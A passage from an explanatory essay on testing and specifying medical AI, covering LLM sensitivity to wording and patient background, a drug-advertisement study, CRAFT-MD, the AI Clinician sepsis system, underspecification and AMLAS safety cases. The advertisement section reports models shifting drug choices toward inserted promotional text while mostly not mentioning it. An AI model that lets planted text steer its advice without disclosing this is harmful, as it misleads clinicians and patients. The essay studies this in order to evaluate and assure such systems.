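| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capital letters | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for only some of the cases. Every figure is statistically significant except the 1.0 for typing errors. Advice to manage at home increased by about 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* gives the increase as 7 to 9 percent, but in the paper that range refers to advice that changed in either direction.

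The models told more patients who needed care to stay at home, but their overall accuracy on these cases did not change. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed this change in the kind of mistake. Women were affected more, and after the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for them than for men.

Some of the changes may have altered the meaning of the message as well as its style. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to make the language more dramatic, with words such as "really" and "very". A patient who is "really very tired" may be sicker than one who is "tired". Hedging can also make a symptom less certain. Extra spaces and capital letters, which a simple program added, don't change the meaning, but they changed the advice too.

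Clinicians might also react to wording. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same types of model and 36 medical students responded to similar variations, and concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the students. Its main evidence was mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that nearly always gives the same answer scores low on this measure even if it never changes its answers, and these models almost never advised managing at home. A model that gives this advice in 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores only 0.14 bits. A student who gives it in 40% of cases and reverses one answer in ten scores about 0.51 bits, and so looks more stable despite changing answers more often. The comparison therefore can't show that models are more easily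 swayed than people.

The same study found a clearer effect from AI-written summaries. When the students read a summary of a simulated conversation between doctor and patient instead of the original case, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The conversation or the summary may have left out important facts or made the symptoms sound milder. Using a language model only to summarise records may therefore still change what a hospital's doctors decide.

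### The same symptoms in different patients

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether patients' backgrounds change the models' advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes how they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each written with 32 different social and demographic backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

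Language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when a case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. All nine models, both proprietary and open-source, showed these patterns, which neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning supported.

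A six-fold difference is too large to dismiss as random variation. The gap in scans is harder to interpret. The models may have recommended too many scans for rich patients, too few for poor ones, or both, and the remedy depends on which it was.

Changing the instructions reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias, Potential for Misdiagnosis*. Instructions can correct some of the effects of the rest of the context, but a hospital that relies on them needs to check the cases where they fail.

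### Instructions, advertisements and earlier answers

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. But irrelevant text could still change the advice of many of the 12 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in their February 2026 versions. The models chose between four drugs for each of 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement for one of the drugs raised the share of answers that chose it from 35% to 47.6% (Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

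The increase varied widely between makers. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), it was more than 20 percentage points for the Gemini models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and drug, the share rose from 0% to 100%. The advertisements shifted the choice between acceptable drugs but did not lead models to recommend unsuitable treatments, which makes the influence hard for a doctor to notice. Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the advertisement. When the models explained their choice in their own words, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

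The advertisement appeared directly before the case, and each conversation contained only one question. Few hospitals would put advertisements into a prompt, but many systems automatically retrieve documents and add them to it. The results suggest that a promotional or one-sided document could influence the advice in the same way, although the study did not test this.

Added text can also make advice safer. In a 2026 study led by Mount Sinai, short safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and 19 of the 20 improved (Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). More than half of the potentially harmful choices remained. Because the reminders changed how the models performed, results from testing a model with one set of instructions may not apply to a hospital that uses another.

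A model's earlier answers can also affect its advice. *Same Facts, Different Updates* describes an experiment in which models divided a medical resource between two people, then received the same scenario with one extra sentence about a patient. Their response to the new fact depended on whether their first answer was still in the conversation. A doctor who asks a follow-up question may therefore get different advice than a colleague who asks about the same patient in a new conversation.

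### Exam questions and patient interviews

Changing the form of a question can make language models less accurate. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in questions from a standard medical exam with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell least for two models trained to reason step by step, from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini. It fell by between 26 and 38 percentage points for the other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B).

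In the original version, a model can recognise one good answer, but in the altered version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same and that a model that reasons should score the same. Doctors might also find the altered version harder, but the study did not test any. Still, patients don't come with a list of options, and a model that picks the most familiar answer even when it is wrong could do the same with an unusual case. The reasoning models' scores fell less, which suggests that newer models may be less vulnerable.

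Whoever writes an exam case has also already done much of a doctor's work by asking the right questions and leaving out most of what doesn't matter. CRAFT-MD (Johri et al., 2025) tests models without this help. One AI agent plays the patient and answers only from the written case, in everyday language. The model under test plays the doctor, asking one question at a time until it is ready to give a diagnosis. GPT-4 diagnosed 82% of cases correctly when it read the full description and 63% when it had to interview the patient. Stanford Medicine (2026) also reports that models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged.

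Such a fall could happen because the model didn't ask about an important symptom, or because it got the information but failed to put it together. CRAFT-MD helps separate these causes by also giving the model a summary of the finished conversation. If accuracy recovers, the conversation contained the necessary information and the model had trouble using it across many messages. If accuracy stays low, the interview probably missed something. The simulated patient is a weakness of the method, because real patients can be vague or forgetful, but can also volunteer a crucial detail that nobody asked about.

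Gourabathina and colleagues combined the two kinds of test by adding typing errors, extra spaces and other changes to 1,333 of the CRAFT-MD cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The average loss was 7.5 points for written cases and 7.6 for conversations with several exchanges, which doesn't support their claim that conversation amplifies the problem. Conversation causes a separate loss because the model has to gather the information first.

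### Which changes are justified

A useful test needs both changes that should alter the advice and changes that should not. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a score of organ function used in several countries. Patients with the same measurements may rightly get different scores if a disease is more common in one country or follow-up care is harder to reach. But the difference is an error if it arises only because nobody calibrated the score for one of the countries. Age, sex and genetic ancestry can also justify a different score, but only where they are medically relevant.

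The same fact can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. Li and colleagues describe a patient with severe symptoms who has not followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist. The patient may live far away or be unable to take time off work. These obstacles don't affect whether the patient needs the specialist, but they should change the plan for getting care. A system that only sends a reminder to book the appointment makes a contextual error. Removing all social information from the prompt would prevent some of the bias that Omar and colleagues found, but would make such errors more likely.

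Researchers therefore have to decide what each change should do to each piece of advice before they run the test.

| Change in the prompt | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces or capital letters | Nothing |
| "He" becomes "she", in a condition that sex does not affect | Nothing |
| The patient has a low income, with the same symptoms | Same tests, but possibly a different follow-up plan |
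| A patient with HIV lives where tuberculosis is common | Consider preventive treatment with isoniazid |
| Kidney function falls below the limit for a drug | Warn the doctor |

Changing a detail of a case can change the correct answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore removed conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping patients' gender. The San Francisco test of tropical diseases did not exclude cases where the correct answer could change.

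For less obvious changes, clinicians can judge each version independently, without knowing which detail the researchers altered. If they recommend the same treatment for both versions but the model still recommends different treatments after repeated sampling, the model's change is probably unjustified. When clinicians disagree with each other, the test can show that the model is sensitive to a detail, but not whether that sensitivity is wrong. Clinicians can also share a bias, so their agreement is stronger evidence when a guideline or patient outcomes support it.

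### Context switching

Li and colleagues propose that medical AI should adapt to its context while in use, without retraining, which they call context switching. The model would identify the specialty, population, user and data involved, and change its reasoning to match. For instance, a system that normally classifies tumours from tissue images might rely on laboratory results and notes when no image was available. If an important fact was missing, the system would request it rather than guess.

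The 2026 *Nature Medicine* version of *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* presents this as an alternative to the methods developers mostly use today.

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters, through further training | Needs carefully chosen data for each task and can make the model worse at others |
| Prompting | The instructions and examples in the prompt | Depends on the user's skill and time |
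| Retrieval | The documents that the software adds to the prompt | Works poorly where relevant documents are scarce, as with rare diseases |
| Context switching | The model's reasoning and its choice of data and tools, during use | Developers have yet to show that it works reliably across many settings |

The approaches in the table overlap. Prompting and retrieval also work during use without retraining, and Li and colleagues list both among the early strategies for context switching. Penda's tool already adapts to Kenya through its instructions. The proposal differs in that the model, rather than a person, would work out which context applies. This could help a busy doctor who has no time to write a careful prompt, or a clinic that can't afford to train its own model.

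One design from Li and colleagues uses several AI agents, with a coordinating agent that sends each task to a specialist agent. For a rare disease that affects both the lungs and the nervous system, the system might connect symptoms that a lung specialist and a neurologist would each see only in part. But errors can build up across steps. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the system detect and revise a faulty step before continuing.

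The proposal is a research agenda illustrated with invented cases, with no experiment comparing context switching with the other methods. The CRAFT-MD result is a reason for caution, because GPT-4 lost much of its accuracy when it had to notice missing information and ask for it, which is central to context switching. Current models are stronger, and GPT-5.2's score of 88% on open-ended conversations is encouraging, but it does not measure how often a model misidentifies the context.

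### More contexts to check

Li and colleagues want models that adapt to "infinitely many" specialties, roles, diseases and populations. Nobody can test infinitely many contexts, and even ten specialties, 20 regions, four types of user and three levels of available data make 2,400 combinations. Estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 cases by the formula that WHO uses for tuberculosis software. Doing this separately for every combination would take about 331,000 cases with known right answers, and repeating each question to measure random variation would multiply the number of answers to check. The vendor could then change the model without notice, and the results might no longer apply.

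Testers can reduce this work by concentrating on common and dangerous situations, or by using results from similar contexts to estimate the rest. A model that doesn't adapt still needs local tests, because it also has to work in all these places, as the tuberculosis software showed.

Adapting advice to the region makes faults harder to recognise. If a model is supposed to ignore the region, a simple program can compare its answers to the same case in two regions and flag every difference beyond random variation, without anyone knowing the right answer. If the model is supposed to adapt, some of those differences are correct and identical answers may be faults, so someone who knows both regions has to judge the answers.

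A model's advice can also depend on details the text doesn't state. Gourabathina and colleagues removed all gender markers from the texts and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. For several of the changes in wording, the advice differed between patients the model guessed were male and those it guessed were female. A clinic might want a model to explain its advice more fully when it infers that a junior clinician wrote the note. The same ability could let the model guess a patient's gender from their writing and change its advice accordingly.

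## Why can the right behaviour not be fully specified in advance?

To rule out unwanted behaviour of this kind, a hospital would have to specify in advance which details should change the advice, and how. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, argue that nobody can complete such a list for systems that take over decisions in complicated settings. They use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. Most complex products have such a gap, and engineers narrow it by reviewing requirements and testing in the field. Burton and colleagues give three reasons why these methods work less well for systems such as driverless cars and clinical decision support.

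### Three causes of the semantic gap

One reason is that the operating environment is open and keeps changing. In sepsis care, new treatments and new bacteria appear, patients arrive after different earlier care, and practice varies between doctors. The bedside nurse also influences what the patient receives. It is also unclear where the environment ends. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* notes that most developers draw the boundary narrowly, for example with mammograms as the input and the chance of cancer as the output. This keeps the specification short but omits differences between health systems that can make the same software less accurate. The alternative is to include the whole clinical team. An automatic insulin pump then has to communicate properly with nurses, doctors and the patient record as well as control blood sugar, and the specification has to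 cover how all of them behave.

Another cause is the complexity of the system. Burton and colleagues describe how a driverless car's software might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, the software might give a 26% probability for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Developers can't write requirements for every such jump because they don't know where the jumps will occur.

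The third cause is that doctors hand decisions over to the system, so its specification has to cover the judgement they used to supply. Keeping a doctor in charge only partly solves this. A doctor who forms an independent opinion every time gains little from the system, while one who accepts its recommendations without question has in effect handed over the decision. This cause probably matters most for decision support, because a doctor who still thinks the case through can catch errors that come from the other two.

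### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, the Imperial College system that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for septic patients, shows that a gap can open even when the design is precise. It works in steps of four hours:

1. The software takes 48 variables from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, chronic illnesses and treatment already given.
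2. It assigns the patient to one of 750 states, each based on a group of past patients with similar values.
3. It recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, so there are 25 possible combinations.

The developers used reinforcement learning, a method that works out from rewards which actions lead to the best eventual result. They rewarded survival for 90 days and penalised death. For each patient state s and dose combination a, the software used about 13,700 past intensive care stays to estimate a value Q(s, a), which is the expected result if a patient in state s receives a now and the best available doses afterwards. The software recommends the combination with the highest value.

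The calculation rests on an assumption about how patients change:

P(next state | current state, dose, everything earlier) = P(next state | current state, dose)

This makes the system memoryless, so how a patient reached a state does not affect the advice. The finished system is in effect a table of 750 rows, each with one recommendation. Its behaviour is therefore completely specified in a narrow sense, but the table does not fully capture what a clinician means by treating the patient well.

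| What a clinician considers | What the AI Clinician uses |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient has been getting better or worse | The current state only |
| The physical examination and the patient's own account | Data in the electronic record |
| Fluid lost through sweat and breath | Nothing, because nobody can record it electronically |
| Whether a sudden change of dose is wise | A new recommendation every four hours, regardless of the last one |
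| How well the patient will live afterwards | Survival at 90 days |

The 750 states also hold less information than the number suggests, because ten yes-or-no questions could distinguish 1,024 kinds of patient. Two patients in the same state get the same advice even if one has been recovering for 12 hours and the other is getting rapidly worse. A doctor might reduce treatment for the first and increase it for the second.

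Because some fluid losses are not recorded, the system's recommendations reflect, at best, the average loss among similar past patients. The system can therefore recommend too little fluid for someone sweating heavily with a fever and too much for someone losing less than average.

Burton and colleagues also point out that doctors tend to make only small changes to fluids and vasopressors from hour to hour, which may be good for patients. The AI Clinician lacks this tendency because a memoryless method can't learn it. Someone has to notice the omission and add a rule, and researchers later retrained the system with an extra safety requirement.

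The developers made these simplifications because the data would otherwise have been far too thin. Even with them, there are 18,750 pairs of a state and a dose combination. The training data covered at most 72 hours per patient, so there were at most about 13 examples per pair on average. Doctors choose some doses much more often than others, so many pairs had fewer. Adding the patient's history would have brought the design closer to what doctors intend, but would also have split the same data into smaller groups.

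### When experts disagree

A specification also needs someone to decide what the right treatment is. Doctors have traditionally favoured fluids for sepsis, but Burton and colleagues cite evidence that large volumes can increase mortality and describe a gradual move towards vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, acknowledge in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the best strategy "remains uncertain". On records from other hospitals, their system would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Specialists who favour early vasopressors would see this as an improvement, while others would see it as overuse of powerful drugs.

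Developers could specify a range that covers every treatment reputable doctors accept. This would rule out some dangerous advice, but it wouldn't determine the dose for a particular patient, which is what the system is for. They could instead follow one school of thought. The specification would then be definite, but it might be wrong, and they would have to revise it as the evidence changed for as long as the system was in use.

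It is also hard to tell from one patient's outcome whether the dose was right. Roughly 20% of patients like these die within 90 days, many despite good treatment, so a death doesn't show that the dose was wrong. More research could resolve this disagreement, unlike the one over the threshold for operating on ovarian tumours.

### Counting the contexts

Even if experts agreed on every case, someone would still have to test the system in each context. Showing that errors are rare takes more cases per context than the 138 needed for a rough estimate of accuracy. Take the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, such as pregnancy, kidney failure or treatment with a blood thinner. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that the system's error rate is no higher than 1% in each of them. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n cases in a row without an error would be 0.99 to the power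 n. The hospital needs enough cases to bring that chance below 5%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 cases without an error. At roughly 300 cases each, all 1,024 combinations would need about 307,000 cases. With 20 facts instead of ten, the total would be about 315 million.

If one error occurs, the hospital needs 473 cases to reach the same conclusion. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Because the 95% confidence level applies to each combination separately, a system with an error rate just above 1% in every combination would still pass in about 50 of the 1,024 by chance.

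Some combinations of facts are so rare that there may be no cases of them. If each fact is true of 10% of patients, independently of the others, a given combination of five true and five false facts occurs in about one patient in 170,000. The hospital would need about 51 million patients to find 300 such patients.

Many of these contexts may not matter. If only four of the ten facts affect the right advice or the system's accuracy, there are 16 combinations, and 4,800 cases are enough. Under the same assumptions about frequency, 93% of patients also have at most two of the ten facts, so testing 56 combinations with 16,800 cases would cover them. A large hospital group could test that many cases using stored records if it knew the right answers.

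The objection is right that 307,000 is not a realistic estimate of how much testing a system needs. But to reduce that number, developers must know which facts matter, and they can be wrong. The Mount Sinai researchers would probably not have listed inverted colours among their ten facts. Illnesses also tend to occur together, so patients with five or six problems are more common than the calculation assumes. These patients are often the sickest, and the sepsis models were less accurate for sicker patients. A test plan that covers the most common 93% could therefore miss many of the people for whom an error is most dangerous.

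### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers often use a test score in place of a full specification. They train a model, measure its accuracy on patients it has not seen, and accept it if the score is high enough. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show that a test score leaves a lot undecided. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on data like the training data. The random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values, can affect which of these models the developers get.

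In one study, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. They performed about equally well on the standard test, but their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The test set for the new camera had only 287 images, though a statistical check suggested that its small size did not explain the extra variation. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a developer who looked only at the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either model.

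D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions, using three network designs and five random seeds for each, on data from 703,782 US veterans. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that doctors don't need to diagnose kidney injury, the scores fell and spread further apart. In two versions that differed only in their seed, these changes reversed different numbers of alert decisions, mostly in different patients or at different times.

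Some change in the predictions was reasonable, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain information about the patient. The disagreement between versions is harder to defend. Nobody had decided how much the model should rely on the timing of tests, so this varied by chance from one version to another.

Underspecification differs from the asthma problem in the pneumonia project. The misleading asthma pattern improved predictions, so retraining on the same data would tend to reproduce it. With underspecification, a model without the fault may score just as well, and the developers only need a way to select it. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and the model was just as accurate on ordinary test data. One extra requirement can therefore remove a known weakness without reducing accuracy, but only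 if someone thinks to add it.

Predictions for an individual can also depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) simulated this by building 1,000 models with the same method, each on a different random sample of 100 people from one population. For one person whose true risk was 50%, the models' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. With samples of 5,000, estimates for such a person were mostly within about 10 percentage points of the true risk.

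Real data on deaths after heart attacks showed a similar pattern. Rebuilding the model on repeated resamples of all 40,830 patients changed its predictions by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. With a subset of 300 patients, the average change was 3 points, and a patient with an original estimate of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%. More data largely solved the problem for this simple model, but more complicated models may need much more. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports that many deep-learning models remain unstable in this way.

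The choice of method matters even with a large dataset. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, built five types of model on 23,034 of the same heart-attack patients. All five had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients from other countries, yet they often gave the same person substantially different risks. The researchers also estimated how many similar patients each prediction effectively rests on:

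effective number = p × (1 − p) / variance of the prediction

Here p is the predicted risk, and the variance measures how much the prediction changes when the model is rebuilt on new samples. For example, if a patient's predicted risk is 20% and the rebuilt models' predictions typically differ by 5 percentage points, the effective number is 0.16 / 0.0025, or 64.

| Type of model | Median effective number | Lowest |
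|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak effects) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 4 | 1 |

The random forest used default settings, so tuning might have improved its figure. The regressions do well partly because they assume that each factor has much the same effect in every combination. This allows predictions about a rare combination to draw on patients who share only some of its features, which is another reason why 300 cases in every context may be unnecessary. But the effective number is meaningful only if the assumption is true. If two conditions are much more dangerous together than separately, a regression that leaves this out will give predictions that look reliable but are wrong for patients who have both.

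### Does learning from data avoid the problem?

A radiologist may recognise a fracture without being able to state a rule for it, and a model can learn from thousands of the radiologist's examples. Burton and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch" in learning from data instead of writing a specification, because developers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended.

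That burden depends on the task. Checking an answer is often easier than writing a rule that produces it, and in diagnosis the right answer may become known later. For example, a sputum test can confirm tuberculosis, and a scan can confirm a fracture. In such cases learning saves a lot of work, though developers still have to choose which contexts to test.

Treatment is harder because each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened under another. Following the AI Clinician's advice just to test it would also be dangerous. Its developers instead used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have done if doctors had followed the system. The estimate relies mainly on patients whose doctors happened to choose the doses the system would have recommended.

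Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' decisions matched the system's advice, but that is weak evidence that the advice is better. Doctors may agree with the system most often in straightforward cases, where patients tend to survive anyway. The evaluation also assumes that the doctors' decisions depended only on the patient's current state in the model. If doctors gave more vasopressors to patients who looked sicker than their recorded data indicated, the comparison is biased against higher doses.

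A randomised trial would avoid this bias. It would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 19%. Even a successful trial would show only that the advice was better on average, and its results for rare kinds of patient could be unclear.

### Doctors are not fully specified either

Nobody writes down what a doctor should do in every case. Doctors qualify by passing exams and working under supervision, and some people propose a similar competency-based review for AI. Doctors also can't fully explain their decisions, and Burton and colleagues note that the explanations doctors give may be rationalisations after the fact. If patients accept doctors despite these limits, it seems inconsistent to require a complete specification for software.

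That is a good argument against requiring completeness, but it doesn't show that the checks used for doctors would be enough for software. An exam covers a small sample of medicine, and it works because people's abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can read retinal photographs from four cameras can probably read them from a fifth. D'Amour and colleagues' models scored equally on the familiar cameras, but those scores did not show which would do best on the new one. GPT-4 was also much less accurate when it had to interview patients, which is another reason to be careful about inferring one skill from another.

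Doctors can also notice that a case is unusual and ask a colleague. The University of York's guidance describes how clinical staff constantly adjust to shortages, uncertainty and incomplete instructions, usually successfully. Some software has a limited ability to flag unfamiliar cases. COMPOSER, for example, returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar data, but it detects only the kinds of unfamiliarity its developers designed it to detect. The AI Clinician assigns every patient, including unusual ones, to one of its 750 states.

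The law supports the supervision of doctors in ways that don't fully apply to software. Burton and colleagues explain that, under English law, a hospital must take care to select, train and monitor its staff, and is liable if an employed doctor negligently harms a patient. Software is not a legal person and can't be negligent. If a doctor reasonably relies on a system's bad advice, the patient may be unable to hold the hospital liable in this way, which weakens the hospital's financial reason to check the system closely. An error in widely used software can also affect many more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because hundreds of hospitals may use the same software.

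In other ways, software is easier to examine than a doctor. A hospital can test a system on thousands of old cases before any patient depends on it, or change one fact in a case and run the system again. A doctor couldn't work through that many cases, and would remember the first version of a case when answering the second. But the results apply only to the version tested, so a hospital would have needed to test each of the ten retinal models separately on the new camera.

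## What can be specified instead?

A hospital can rule out fluid doses that are clearly dangerous for septic patients, even though nobody can write down the right dose for every one of them. It can also state which patients a decision support system is for, how accurate the system has to be and when it should give no answer. These partial specifications don't determine the right output for a particular patient, but they are short enough to write and definite enough to test.

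### Bounds on use

Specification usually starts with the intended use, meaning the declared purpose, users, patients and setting. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* tells manufacturers to define it at the start, including its limitations, so that nobody uses the system for tasks its makers never tested. The intended use should also include limits on the inputs. If the stroke detector at the Mayo Clinic had come with a stated minimum radiation dose, staff would have known not to rely on it for their low-dose scans.

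Such limits keep the system close to the conditions in which it was tested, but they can exclude patients who need help. At Michigan, the second Epic sepsis model required a blood count, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

The intended use also includes how clinicians work with the output. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue. The US regulator approved it only as a second reader, so the pathologist must make a diagnosis before seeing the software's result. British and European approvals also let pathologists see the result from the start. When pathologists at three English centres used the software as a second reader, they changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected treatment (*An evaluation of artificial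 intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*). The software's effect can't be counted this way if pathologists see its result from the start, because there is no independent first diagnosis to compare.

A description of the setting is useful only if it matches what staff actually do. University of York's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment* asks developers to describe "work-as-done" rather than "work-as-imagined", and to include emergencies and maintenance as well as routine days. For example, a hospital's policy may require nurses to read every alert immediately. If a nurse with eight patients opens most charts only every three hours, a warning about the next four hours may be seen too late. Interviews and simulations with staff can reveal such problems before the system is in use. For an automatic infusion pump, University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* suggests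 that these interviews and simulations might lead to a manual override and training that maintains the skills staff need when the pump fails.

Software can enforce only some of these limits. It can block an alert for children because it has each patient's age, but it can't detect whether a pathologist had reached a diagnosis before looking at the screen.

### Hazards in place of correct actions

Experts disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, but they agree more easily on some dangerous mistakes. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used such mistakes to test the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors. They drew on clinicians' opinions and published evidence to define four hazardous scenarios in which a patient probably gets too much or too little treatment. They then looked for these scenarios at 984,269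 decision points in intensive care patients' records.

| Hazardous choice | Situation | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less, and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
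| Highest fluid dose | Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already retained, and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The blood pressures are averages over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, which doctors measure in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient needs fluid.

Festor and colleagues report that clinicians made hazardous choices at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of the total. (The table's rows add up to 22,489, perhaps because some decisions fit more than one scenario.) The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 such choices. Its rate was significantly lower than the clinicians' in every scenario except giving no fluid to patients with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, one of the four studied. This situation arose only 661 times, so a modest difference would have been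 hard to detect.

The researchers then retrained the system and subtracted 30 points from its reward whenever a decision in the training data matched a hazardous scenario. The retrained system made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original. It recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated. Its estimated benefit to patients was only slightly lower than the original's, but that estimate has the weaknesses of any estimate based on past records.

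A penalty discourages hazardous choices without forbidding them, which is why nearly 19,000 remained. Because all four scenarios depend only on recorded measurements, a simple program could check each recommendation and block any that matched one. But doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after a traumatic brain injury, or after bleeding around the brain has narrowed its arteries. A ban on the highest vasopressor dose above a pressure of 95 could block correct advice for these patients. The rule needs exceptions, and someone has to think of them and make sure the system receives the relevant diagnosis.

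The clinicians' figures also suggest that the rules are too broad. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of cases of very low blood pressure. Either they very often overlooked a serious danger, or the rule labels many sensible decisions hazardous. Festor and colleagues found that these decisions were more common in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, whom doctors may have judged well enough to wait. The records probably also include some dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them.

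Part of the 12% reduction may come from treating patients whose doctors had good reasons not to treat them. The study compared choices rather than outcomes, so it can't show whether the retrained system would have saved lives. Its list of hazards is also incomplete. For example, it omits giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure, which Festor and colleagues say a finished system should consider.

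### From hazards to a safety case

The study followed a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, first set it out. Its product is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

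1. Describe the model's role and setting, and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn those hazards into requirements that developers can test, such as a maximum rate of missed cases.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way of training it.
5. Test the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the working system, and plan how to monitor it.

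Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. For example, if a model fails on noisy scans in testing, they may need to add a requirement about noise and collect more scans.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows how a team can search for hazards. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers studied a neural network that recommends the same two treatments as the AI Clinician. They went through each step of a patient's care and asked what could go wrong, using prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether giving vasopressors earlier is better.

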